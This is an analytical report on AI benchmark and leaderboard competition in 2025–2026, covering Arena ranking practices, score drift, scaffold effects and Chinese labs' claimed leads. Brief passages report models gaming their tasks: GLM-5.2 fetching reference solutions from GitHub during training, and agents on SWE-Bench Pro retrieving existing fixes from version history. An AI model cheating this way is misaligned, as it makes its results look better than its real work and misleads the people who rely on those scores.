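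These practices mostly helped large American companies with closed models. Meta and xAI, followers at the time, were also among the developers whose models Arena showed most often. Chinese labs with open-weight models probably got less data from Arena than their American competitors did, so these practices can't easily explain why Chinese models did well there.

### What Arena changed

LMArena denied having an "unstated policy" and noted that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to revise them to say explicitly that developers may test several versions at once, which the public rules had not clearly stated.

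In July 2025 Arena began to discard most repeats of very common prompts, which removed about a tenth of all votes. It also began to give more weight to contests between models it seldom shows, so that popular models no longer dominate the calculation. This widened the margins of error and produced more ties. In September 2025 it added a filter for users with abnormal voting patterns. It also began to label a model's score "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive. Arena had originally planned to apply it only to developers that tested more than ten versions in parallel.

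The rules in force by October 2026, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also address the Maverick problem. A developer that launches a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model, and Arena removes the entry if the two differ. The 30 April 2026 version still let developers choose a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) for tests of their public models, but Arena has since removed the sentence allowing this.

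Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of private versions (they suggested three at a time) and to publish every score, but Arena adopted neither proposal. Under the current rules, Meta could not list a special Maverick as it did in 2025, but it could still run 27 private tests and withdraw the versions it didn't like.

### Qwen 3.8 Max and the drift of early scores

A new model's score can also change after release without anyone gaming it. Arena added Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max to the chat ranking on 2 August 2026. *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, lists it fifth, the highest of any Chinese model. *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (杨, 2026) gives its position in mid-October, and later IT之家 summaries cover November.

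| Week | Rank | Score | Votes | Points behind first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July–2 August | 5 | 1,496 ± 10 | 3,327 | 13 |
| 12–18 October | 22 | 1,483 | not given | 42 |
| 9–15 November | 25 | 1,484 ± 5 | 36,936 | 42 |
| 16–22 November | 26 | 1,484 ± 4 | 40,248 | 43 |

Qwen's August score matched the frontier of public models because its range overlapped with that of the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (1,509 ± 6). Later votes showed that Qwen was behind. Its expected share of votes against the top model fell from 48% in August to 44% in November.

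Qwen's score fell by 12 points, slightly more than Arena's margin of error. Had it kept its 1,484 points, it would have ranked around 13th in August, so the drop explains roughly eight of the 21 places it lost. It lost the rest mainly because better models arrived. The whole scale did not shift by nearly 12 points. Over the same period, Fable 5 fell from 1,509 to 1,504, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which entered the ranking the same week as Qwen, rose from 1,485 to 1,488.

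First scores can therefore be too low as well as too high. But the ones that make headlines are more often too high, because good luck helped put them near the top. A new model that enters the top five on 3,000 votes will probably slip a little, whoever made it.

A small drop in score now moves a model down many places because scores at the top of the ranking are so close. In the week to 22 November, two points separated seventh place from tenth. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) found in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* that scores had grown closer over time. They model developers as competitors who divide their investment among several abilities, such as mathematics and coding, to win as many comparisons as possible. If each further improvement takes more investment than the last, developers that are behind gain more from the same investment and the gap narrows. In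 Arena's data, developers did improve most in the categories where they trailed, though they kept their particular strengths.

### Google's return with Gemini 4

Google's rise in the autumn of 2026 lasted longer. In the week Qwen 3.8 Max came fifth, Anthropic had seven of the top ten places, Meta had two, and Google had none. In July, scaling01 had also ranked Google behind the leading Chinese labs, so Google was a follower on both measures that summer.

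Arena added Google's Gemini 4 Argon to the chat ranking on 30 September. In the week of 12 October, Argon was first with 1,525 points, 18 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Carbon entered in first place with 1,526 points in the week of 9 November, and Argon was second. Gemini 4 Neon entered in third place the following week, according to IT之家. Google still held first place on 22 November.

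Argon's score also drifted, from 1,525 to 1,522 and then 1,520, but its final score was based on 27,193 votes, with a margin of error of 5 points either way. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,506 ± 6, so Google's lead over Anthropic was larger than the margins of error. Google's lead over Meta was less certain, because the range for Meta's Muse Wonder overlapped with Argon's. Muse Wonder scored 1,511 ± 6 in both November weeks, placing third and then fourth. Nineteen months after the Maverick episode, Meta had a model that stayed near the top as votes came in.

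Google's lead was also limited to chat. In the same November weeks, Anthropic led Arena's leaderboards for front-end coding, where Google's best model came fourth, and for agents, where Google's best came third. The highest-ranked Chinese model for chat in the week to 22 November was Kimi K3, in 22nd place, although it had done far better in front-end coding that summer.

### Image and video generation

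Chinese labs have had more success with image and video models. ByteDance makes Seedream for images and Seedance for video, Alibaba makes Wan, the short-video company Kuaishou makes Kling, and Tencent makes Hunyuan Image. Arena ranks these models by the same kind of blind vote it uses for chat models.

Seedance 1.0 led the video ranking of the testing firm Artificial Analysis in June 2025, two months before Arena opened its own video boards. Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, which Arena listed on 4 October 2025, led the text-to-image board, ahead of Google's Nano Banana. Google's next version, Nano Banana Pro, joined the board on 21 November and took first place. Tencent's lead therefore lasted at most seven weeks, about as long as the typical lead on the ECI.

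Other first places are harder to date, because Arena's changelog records when each model joined a board but not where it ranked. Early results on the video boards also came from a different group of voters, who used a Discord server where people could judge clips that someone else had requested. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt has been able to vote, so a video rank from 2025 isn't directly comparable with a later one.

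By the second half of 2026, Chinese models were close to the top of these rankings but no longer first. Seedream 5.0 Pro was sixth for images in the week to 2 August. In the video ranking for the week of 9 November, Seedance 2.0 was sixth, Seedance 2.5 seventh and Wan 3.0 eighth. IT之家 placed Chinese models among the top five for video in its headline that week, which doesn't match the ranks in the article.

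Leads probably came more easily here partly because the strongest American labs competed less. Anthropic, which held most of the top places in chat that summer, has no image or video generator on Arena. OpenAI's Sora 2 joined the text-to-video board in October 2025, and Arena's changelog lists no newer OpenAI video model in the following year. In the same period, Alibaba entered four versions of Wan and ByteDance entered three of Seedance.

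Competing may also cost less. Small specialist companies such as Ideogram, Recraft and Krea regularly enter the image boards, while far fewer firms that small appear near the top of the chat ranking. If a good image model needs less computing power than a good chat model, a shortage of advanced chips hurts Chinese labs less in image generation. ByteDance and Kuaishou also run enormous short-video platforms, which could supply training material that most American labs lack. Both explanations are plausible, but the rankings can't show how much either contributed.

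Votes are also better evidence of quality for images than for chat. A voter can see the whole image and judge whether it is attractive and matches the request, which is most of what an image model is for. Someone who asks a chat model about tax law may not notice that the answer is wrong. First place for images is a narrower achievement than first place for chat, but voters are less likely to have missed a weakness in the model.

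## Leads on tool-use and coding benchmarks, July 2025 to June 2026

People cannot tell at a glance whether a model has repaired a large program or found an obscure fact online, so they rely on agentic benchmarks, most of which check the model's work with an answer key or a set of software tests. Between July 2025 and June 2026, xAI and two Chinese start-ups, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, announced first places on several of these benchmarks. The labs ran most of them themselves.

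### Grok 4, July 2025

xAI was a follower again by the summer of 2025, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had overtaken Grok 3 in March. It released Grok 4 on 9 July and made much of its score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). According to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, nearly 1,000 experts wrote the exam's 2,500 questions, which range from the classics to quantum chemistry.

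Grok 4 answered 25.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam correctly on its own and 38.6% when it could search the web and run code. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a newsletter article, gives scores of 21.6% and 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 21% and 24.9% for OpenAI's o3. Grok 4 therefore led by about 4 points without tools and by almost 12 with them. In the launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), xAI says it used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to search and what to search for. That training probably accounts for much of the difference, though a better search tool would also raise the score.

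xAI also sold Grok 4 Heavy, which has several copies of the model work on a question at once. It scored 44.4% on HLE. xAI called it the first model to reach 50%, but that figure (50.7%) covers only the questions without images.

The ordinary Grok 4 held first place on HLE for eight days. On 17 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and reported a score of 41.6%. When OpenAI ran up to eight attempts at once and kept the answer the model was most confident in, the score rose to 44.4%, the same as Grok 4 Heavy's.

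Grok 4's lead on ARC-AGI-2 was more secure. In this test, a model must work out the rule behind each coloured-grid puzzle from a few examples. Grok 4 solved 15.9%, nearly twice the 8.6% solved by the next-best model, Claude Opus 4. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, confirmed the score on puzzles it keeps private, so xAI could not have trained on them. The lead did not depend on tools and lasted three months, a long time for this period. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro passed Grok 4 in October with 18.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 31.1% in November.

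### Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025

On 6 November 2025, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model it had trained to alternate between reasoning and using tools for as many as 200 to 300 consecutive tool calls. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* claimed the best results so far on HLE with tools, at 44.9%, and on BrowseComp, at 60.2%. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and people who tried it scored 29.2%. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025) reproduces the comparison with other models, in which GPT-5 came second on BrowseComp with 54.9%.

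Moonshot's comparison on HLE was fairly careful. It tested its model on the questions without images. OpenAI's published score of 35.2% for GPT-5 covered the full set, so Moonshot ran GPT-5 again on the smaller set and got 41.7%. For Grok 4, it used xAI's figure of 41.0%, which was higher than the 38.6% from its own test.

It also blocked the model from visiting Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and test data, because the model might find HLE's answers there. With the site unblocked, K2 Thinking scored 51.3%, a gain of 6.4 points, which is twice its lead over GPT-5. A lab that lets a model browse the web and forgets to block such pages could set a record by accident.

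Without tools, K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 and Grok 4. Moonshot reported 23.9% for K2 Thinking, 26.3% for GPT-5 and 25.4% for Grok 4. Artificial Analysis measured 22.3%, 26.5% and 23.9%, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*. But in its test on τ²-Bench Telecom, where the model acts as a customer-service agent for a phone company, K2 Thinking came first with 93%, ahead of two models at 87%. So an outside test also found the model very good at using tools, though a US government evaluation that month, described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, concluded only that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release.

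Moonshot's 60.2% on BrowseComp is a record only among the models in its table. OpenAI had reported 68.9% for ChatGPT agent in July. It is fair to leave that agent out of a table of models, because OpenAI offered it only inside ChatGPT and not as a model that developers could use, but the omission does not make 60.2% the best result so far.

K2 Thinking's lead on HLE ended after twelve days, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November and reported a score of 45.8% with search and code. The two models roughly matched with tools, since this was less than a point above K2 Thinking's score, though Gemini 3 Pro was tested on the full set of questions and K2 Thinking only on the text-only set. Without tools, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5%, nearly 14 points above K2 Thinking.

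### DeepSeek's olympiad models, late 2025

While Moonshot worked on tools, DeepSeek returned to mathematical proofs, which it had left out of R1's training, and released DeepSeekMath-V2 with open weights on 27 November 2025. DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs and rewarded another for writing proofs that earned good grades. Because the grader could report faults that didn't exist, DeepSeek also trained a check on whether the reported faults were real. The proof-writing model also learned to grade its own work, so it could find and fix errors before finishing.

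The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for North American university students, where the best human score was 90. These results took a great deal of computing because the model wrote many candidate proofs for each problem, checked them and revised the best. On 1 December DeepSeek followed with V3.2-Speciale, a more general reasoning model that could not use tools, and reported gold-medal scores for it at the 2025 olympiads in mathematics and informatics.

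DeepSeek matched the leading labs' olympiad result four months later. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both solved five of the six problems in July, with experimental models they didn't release at the time. DeepSeek put that ability into a model anyone could download. A lead on the Putnam is harder to rule out, because the American labs had not published comparable scores, but one near-perfect result on an old public exam is weak evidence of a lead.

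### Two Chinese models on SWE-Bench Pro, April 2026

By early 2026 the best models were scoring close to the maximum on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test on which R1 had tied with o1. Developers moved to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder version from the data company Scale AI. According to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, the older test has 500 tasks, all in Python, while the public part of the new one has 731 tasks in four programming languages.

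Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.1 on 7 April and reported a score of 58.4%, just above GPT-5.4's. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, according to Caixin Global's *Moonshot AI Launches New Model With Improved Coding and Agent Capabilities* (2026).

| Released | Model | Reported score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | OpenAI |
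| 7 April | GLM-5.1 | 58.4% | Z.ai |
| Same week | Claude Mythos Preview (not public) | 77.8% | Anthropic |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | Anthropic |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 | 58.6% | Moonshot AI |
| Late April | GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | OpenAI |
| 13 June | GLM-5.2 | 62.1% | Z.ai |

GLM-5.1 was first among public models for nine days. The blogger baeseokjae (2026) says it ranked first on Scale AI's leaderboard, but *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks* attributes the score to Z.ai's own tests. It led GPT-5.4 by 0.7 points, or about five tasks out of 731. If the tasks are a random sample of the repairs people might ask for, each score has a margin of error of about 3.6 points. By the strict definition, GLM-5.1 therefore matched the public frontier but did not lead it. It was 19 points behind Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview, which was announced the same week.

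Other results also suggest that GLM-5.1 was a close follower. Z.ai's own average of SWE-Bench Pro and two other coding tests was 54.9 for GLM-5.1, 57.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 58 for GPT-5.4, according to *Z.ai Gears GLM-5.1 for Long-Running Agentic Work*. On Arena's coding board, where visitors compare websites and apps that models built, GLM-5.1 came third with 1,530, behind Claude Opus 4.6 with and without extended reasoning, at 1,542 and 1,548. It was further back in science and mathematics, scoring 86.2% on GPQA Diamond compared with 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

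Z.ai also reported that its model scored highest of those it tested on CyberGym, a test of computer-security skills, with 68.7% to Opus 4.6's 66.6%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused some tasks on safety grounds, and refusals count as failures, so a model with weaker safeguards can score higher without being more capable. Mythos Preview, which was not in Z.ai's comparison, scored 83.1%.

Kimi K2.6 never led on SWE-Bench Pro, because Opus 4.7 had come out four days earlier with a score almost six points higher. *Kimi K2.6*, Moonshot AI's technical description of the model, has a comparison table that includes Opus 4.6 instead. Moonshot had seen the Opus 4.7 system card, since it took several rivals' scores on another test from it. Preparing a launch takes weeks, and nobody expects a lab to rerun everything for a rival released four days before. But readers who saw K2.6 at the top of the table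 could easily have thought it was the best public model at repairing software.

Within that table K2.6 came first on only three tests: SWE-Bench Pro, HLE with tools, and DeepSearchQA, which tests thorough web research. It came last of the four main models on HLE without tools, two mathematics competitions, and GPQA Diamond. K2 Thinking had shown the same split between work with and without tools.

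| Model | HLE alone | HLE with tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (text-only) | 23.9% | 44.9% | 21.0 |
| GPT-5 (text-only) | 26.3% | 41.7% | 15.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 34.7% | 54.0% | 19.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0% | 53.0% | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |

One explanation for these leads is that a model with gaps in its knowledge has more to gain from a search engine. R1 had been weakest on obscure facts, and a lab with less computing power may find it easier to teach a model to look things up than to make it memorize more. If so, the leads were real and useful, because most people who use an agent will let it search. The other explanation is that Moonshot tuned its search set-up for its own model and copied most of its rivals' scores from elsewhere. Both explanations are probably partly true.

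### How a change of set-up reverses an order

A language model can't edit a file or open a web page by itself. Another program, called a scaffold or harness, passes the model's requests to the computer and returns the results. The scaffold determines which tools the model has, how much of its earlier work it can see, and when it must stop. When a developer reports that a model solved 58% of a set of tasks, the score depends on both the model and the scaffold.

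OpenAI reported a score of 57.7% on SWE-Bench Pro for GPT-5.4, and Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. Taken at face value, these scores give GPT-5.4 a lead of 4.3 points, or about 31 tasks. CAIS then ran both models in the same scaffold, Terminus-2, which gives a model a bare command line and no special tools.

| Model | Developer's figure | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% |
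| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| Difference | GPT-5.4 ahead by 4.3 | Opus 4.6 ahead by 6.2 |

The order reversed, with a swing of 10.5 points. That is fifteen times the lead GLM-5.1 claimed over GPT-5.4.

To see where the difference came from, CAIS also ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding program, and got 54.7%. The choice of program therefore explains a little over half of GPT-5.4's drop, and differences in hardware or time limits, or CAIS's stricter rules, may explain the rest. Switching from Terminus-2 to Codex raised the score of the smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, from 37.4% to 52.1%. OpenAI presumably trains its models to work in Codex, and a small model has more trouble with unfamiliar tools.

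For comparing models, testing them all in one scaffold is better than testing each in a different one, though the shared scaffold may suit one lab's models better than another's. Tests in a lab's own scaffold are useful too, because a programmer who pays for GPT-5.4 will probably use it in Codex and cares how well it does there. The two kinds of test measure different things, so mixing them in one table makes the scores hard to compare.

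The Chinese labs' tables mixed scores from different scaffolds. Z.ai ran GLM-5.1 in a scaffold called OpenHands, according to Tabbit's *GLM-5.1* (2026), and listed Opus 4.6 at 57.3%. Moonshot ran K2.6 in its own scaffold, adapted from one called SWE-agent, and copied Anthropic's figure of 53.4% for Opus 4.6. As a result, Opus 4.6 trailed GLM-5.1 by 1.1 points in one table and K2.6 by 5.2 points in the other, on the same test. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, NVIDIA (2026) lists GLM-5.1 at 63.5% in one scaffold and 69.0% in Claude Code, the coding program Anthropic makes for its own models.

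For one set of olympiad-style questions, Moonshot copied the scores of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 from the blog of Z.ai, another follower, and so relied on that lab's tests of the leaders. Moonshot had been more careful with K2 Thinking. GPT-5 scored 65.6% in the paper that introduced those questions, but 76% when Moonshot ran it again. If Moonshot had used the paper's score, K2 Thinking, at 78.6%, would have appeared to lead by 13 points instead of fewer than three.

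Rankings can also depend on how repeated attempts are scored. K2.6's table gives two scores for an agentic benchmark called Claw Eval. The strict score is the share of tasks a model solved in all three attempts, and the lenient score is the share it solved in at least one. A model with a 70% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 34% chance (0.7³) of solving it all three times and a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of solving it at least once. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest strict score, 70.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest of the four models, 57.8%. Gemini had the highest lenient score, 82.9%. The strict score is the better guide for someone who wants to leave an agent to work unsupervised.

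Running several copies at once has a similar effect. K2 Thinking's "heavy mode" ran eight attempts and combined them, which raised its HLE score from 44.9% to 51.0%. By April 2026 Moonshot's models could also divide a job among sub-agents. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* describes a model that can use up to 100, and K2.6 can use 300. On BrowseComp a single K2.6 agent scored 83.2%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro (85.9%) and Opus 4.6 (83.7%). The K2.6 swarm scored 86.3%, which would put it first. This is fine as a product, but the comparison is between a group of agents and single agents, and the customer pays for the whole group.

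SWE-Bench Pro draws its tasks from bugs that programmers on real projects fixed long ago, so a model can also look up the answer instead of working it out. CAIS found agents searching the project's version history for the fix or downloading the corrected code from GitHub. It hid the history, blocked GitHub and warned that stronger models may find other routes. The original SWE-agent leaves the full history in place. Moonshot based its scaffold on SWE-agent and did not say whether it had changed this, so K2.6's score, like anyone else's, may include some fixes that the model looked up.

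### GLM-5.2 and the missing Claude models, June 2026

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.2, did well in tests run by others. It became available on 13 June 2026, with the same number of parameters as GLM-5.1 but more training on long tasks. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a newsletter article, these tasks required a change of training method. Z.ai had trained earlier GLM models with GRPO, the method also used for R1, but the new tasks ran so long that it had to split attempts into pieces. GRPO requires comparing attempts with one another, which is hard to do with pieces, so Z.ai went back to PPO. The model also learned to cheat more often than GLM-5.1 had, for example by fetching reference solutions from GitHub. In response, Z.ai added a filter to flag suspicious tool calls and a second model to judge them, and gave GLM-5.2 dummy data whenever it tried a shortcut.

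GLM-5.2 caught up with OpenAI's best public model on GDPval-AA but was well short of Anthropic's. In this test, Artificial Analysis gives models office tasks such as writing reports and preparing spreadsheets, and frontier models from several labs compare the results. GLM-5.2 came third with 1,524 points, behind two Claude models at 1,783 and 1,615. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) called it effectively level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had 1,514. If these points work like Arena's, the judges should prefer GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.5 about 51% of the time, but they should prefer the second-placed Claude to GLM-5.2 63% of the time and the first-placed one 82% of the time.

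These scores are from version 2 of the test, which sets human performance at 1,000 and allows a model 250 turns instead of 100. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* listed GPT-5.5 at 1,769 points under the previous version in early June. Comparing that score with GLM-5.2's version 2 score would show a 245-point gap that did not exist.

On Arena's coding board, GLM-5.2 was second with 1,593 points, ahead of every version of GPT-5.5 and behind Claude Fable 5, which had 1,654. With that gap, visitors should prefer Fable 5's page about 59% of the time. Willison found GLM-5.2's rank impressive because the model takes only text as input, so it can't look at the pages it builds. GLM-5.2 also had one narrow first place, on PostTrainBench, where an agent has to improve four small language models by further training. It scored 34.3%, compared with 34.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 30.7% for Fable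 5. The lead over Opus 4.8 is so small that it counts only as a match.

*China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) called GLM-5.2 the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark. Whether it was the first depends on whether Arena's coding board counts as major, since GLM-5.1 had ranked third there in April.

GLM-5.2 may have ranked so high because its main rival, Anthropic's Fable 5, was unavailable. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. Days later the US government ordered it to block the model for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, and Anthropic cut off every customer to make sure it complied, as DW reported. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

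The suspension made little difference to the rankings. Arena kept Fable 5 on its coding board, where GLM-5.2 was second. On GDPval-AA, both Claude models stayed above GLM-5.2. On Artificial Analysis's composite index, however, *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* placed it third "among all currently available models" with 51 points, behind Opus 4.8 with 56 and GPT-5.5 with 55. It would have been fourth with Fable 5 included. By 2 July it was fifth, according to AsiaOne's *A new, inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

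The suspension probably helped GLM-5.2 much more with customers. Experts quoted by AsiaOne thought the curbs on Anthropic and a delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had increased demand for it. Developers who had lost access to Fable 5 could download GLM-5.2 and keep it regardless of later government decisions, or pay Z.ai to use it at roughly a sixth of the price of the closed American models. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the Chinese model was as good as those "currently available" from OpenAI and Anthropic. He was close to right about the models on sale that week, but they did not include Anthropic's best public model.

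Z.ai reported in *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* that GLM-5.2 scored 62.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. This was almost four points higher than GLM-5.1's score but two points lower than the score that put Opus 4.7 in first place in April.

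## Kimi K3 and first place in front-end coding, July 2026

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came first on Arena's coding board a month after another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, came second. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so it competed with the newest public models of both leading labs from its first day. DeepSeek, by contrast, had released R1 just before a series of American models.

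Moonshot described K3 in a launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), and later in a technical report and model card with the same title. The company wrote at launch that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall but consistently beat the other models Moonshot had tested.

### How Moonshot built a larger model

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many small networks, called experts. For each token, a router in each of these layers picks 16 of 896 experts, and two more are always used. The model can therefore store a great deal without using all its parameters for every token.

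At launch, thezvi estimated that K3 uses 50 billion parameters for each token, which matches the share of experts it activates (16 of 896, or 1.8%) multiplied by its 2.8 trillion total parameters. The model card lists 104 billion, because some parts of the model, such as the attention layers, run for every token. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives 49 billion for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

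Moonshot made two main changes to the architecture. One of them, Kimi Delta Attention, reduces the computation needed to process long texts. In ordinary attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. Kimi Delta Attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size. At each token, the model fades parts of the summary and adds new information, which takes the same amount of work however long the text is. A fixed-size summary loses details, so after every three of these layers, K3 has a layer that can look back at the whole text. K3 can take in a million tokens at once, compared with K2's 128,000, according to arxiviq's digest of the technical report, *Kimi K3*.

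The other change, Attention Residuals, affects how information moves between layers. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total and passes the total on, so a late layer can't easily pick out what an early one contributed. K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks and keeps a separate summary of each. Every layer then assigns a weight to each summary. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), which analyses K3's published weights, counts at most nine sources per layer, including the original input and the unfinished block.

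Moonshot says these changes, together with a smaller share of active experts and better data and training recipes, made K3's "scaling efficiency" about 2.5 times K2's. This means the new recipe should need only 40% of the computing power that K2's needed to reach a given quality. K3 also does about 3.2 times as much computation per token as K2, which used 32.6 billion parameters for each token. If Moonshot trained both models on the same amount of text, K3's training was equivalent to using about eight times as much computing power on K2's recipe (3.2 × 2.5), and the increase in size contributed more than the gain in efficiency.

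Moonshot measured the 2.5 figure against its own older model, so it can't show whether Moonshot trains more efficiently than Anthropic or OpenAI. Gavin Leech, whom thezvi quotes, thought most of the technical changes were familiar or close to methods other labs had used. Some came from open research. Interconnects, the newsletter of AI researcher Nathan Lambert, traces Kimi Delta Attention to work that academics did much to advance and published in late 2024. Alibaba and Nvidia use related designs.

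### Eleven days in first place

Visitors to Arena's front-end coding board judge the part of a website or app that users see and click on. K3 took first place there on 16 July with 1,679 points, ahead of Fable 5 with 1,631 and Sol with 1,618, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*. Moonshot's previous model had ranked 18th. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, a newsletter article, adds that K3 came first in six of the board's seven categories.

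With these scores, voters should prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 57% of the time and to Sol's about 59%. K3 led in the strict sense, because its range and Fable 5's would not overlap even if each model had only Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes.

The size of the lead is less certain. Arena had recalculated Fable 5's score on 12 July using only votes since 1 July, when Anthropic restored access to the model. K3 led the recalculated score by 48 points, but would have led Fable 5's June score of 1,654 by 25. Arena had also tested Sol in OpenAI's Codex program at the "xhigh" setting, one step below maximum effort, while K3 ran at maximum effort because Moonshot offered no other setting at launch.

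K3 ranked ninth in chat in the week to 19 July, with 1,486 ± 11 points, level with Sol and clearly behind Fable 5, which had 1,507 ± 7, IT之家 reported. On Arena's separate ranking for coding questions in chat, K3 was tenth with 1,529 ± 22, behind Claude Opus 4.7 with 1,553 ± 7. K3 had only 798 votes there, so that gap could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that K3 was the best at coding in general.

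Front-end work may have suited K3 because web pages are partly visual, and voters can see at once which page looks better. Moonshot emphasised K3's ability to use screenshots of its work to find and correct problems, which GLM-5.2 could not do.

K3 lost first place to Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 5, which was out by 24 July, the date of the scores in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). An automated news summary, 0dev's *Kimi K3 Leads Front-End Development as Claude Dominates Arena AI Rankings* (2026), still had K3 first on the front-end board in the week of 20 July. Arena added Opus 5 to its coding boards on 27 July. Another 0dev summary, *Claude Opus 5 with Max Reasoning Tops LMSYS Arena Leaderboards*, has Opus 5 first at maximum effort and third at its default setting. K3 therefore led for eleven days, from 16 to 27 July.

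IT之家's table for the week to 2 August has Opus 5 at 1,705 points and K3 at 1,676. K3 lost first place because Opus 5 was better, not because early luck had inflated K3's score, which had fallen only three points since launch. Luck may have inflated Qwen 3.8 Max's early score in chat. Moonshot had promised to publish K3's weights by 27 July and released its technical report that day, so K3 lost first place at about the time people could first download it.

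### Moonshot's 35 tests

K3 also did well on broader measures. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, third behind Fable 5 (60) and Sol (59). The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports a score of 61 for Opus 5, whose entry moved K3 to fourth. Interconnects reported that K3 was second on another composite index, from the testing firm Vals AI.

Moonshot AI published 35 scores at launch. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. It was ahead of every model in the table on seven, some by as little as a tenth of a point. This selection shows the range:

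| Test | K3 | Fable 5 | Sol | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon (long software tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| BrowseComp (facts hard to find online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
| AutomationBench (agent work) | 30.8 | 29.1 | 29.7 | 27.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| HLE without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
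| HLE with tools | 56.0 | 63.0 | 58.0 | 57.9 |

The choice of tests favoured K3. Twelve of the 35 scores were for agent work, twelve for images, eight for coding and only three for reasoning and knowledge. The table had no dedicated test of computer security, no FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) and no ARC-AGI puzzles. Outside testers later found K3 further behind in security and mathematics. The model card added CritPt, a test of research-level scientific reasoning, on which K3 scored 23.4 and Sol 32.3.

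On HLE, K3 depended less on tools than Moonshot's earlier models had. It scored almost nine points higher than Kimi K2.6 without tools but only two points higher with them. This is what one would expect from a larger model that remembers more, since K2.6 could already look up much of what K3 has learned.

Safety filters lowered some of the American scores. When Fable 5 declines a request under Anthropic's usage policy, the weaker Opus 4.8 may take over. According to the model card, this happened on 35% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a benchmark on which K3 beat Fable 5 by seven points. Opus 4.8 alone scored 40.0 on it, so switching models during a task may have hurt Fable 5's score more than using a weaker model did.

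Sol scored 64.8% on Moonshot's private coding test, compared with K3's 72.9%, but it refused 10 of the 80 tasks. If those refusals counted as failures, Sol solved about 74% of the tasks it attempted, slightly more than K3's share of the full set. A customer whose work triggers the filters still gets less from Sol.

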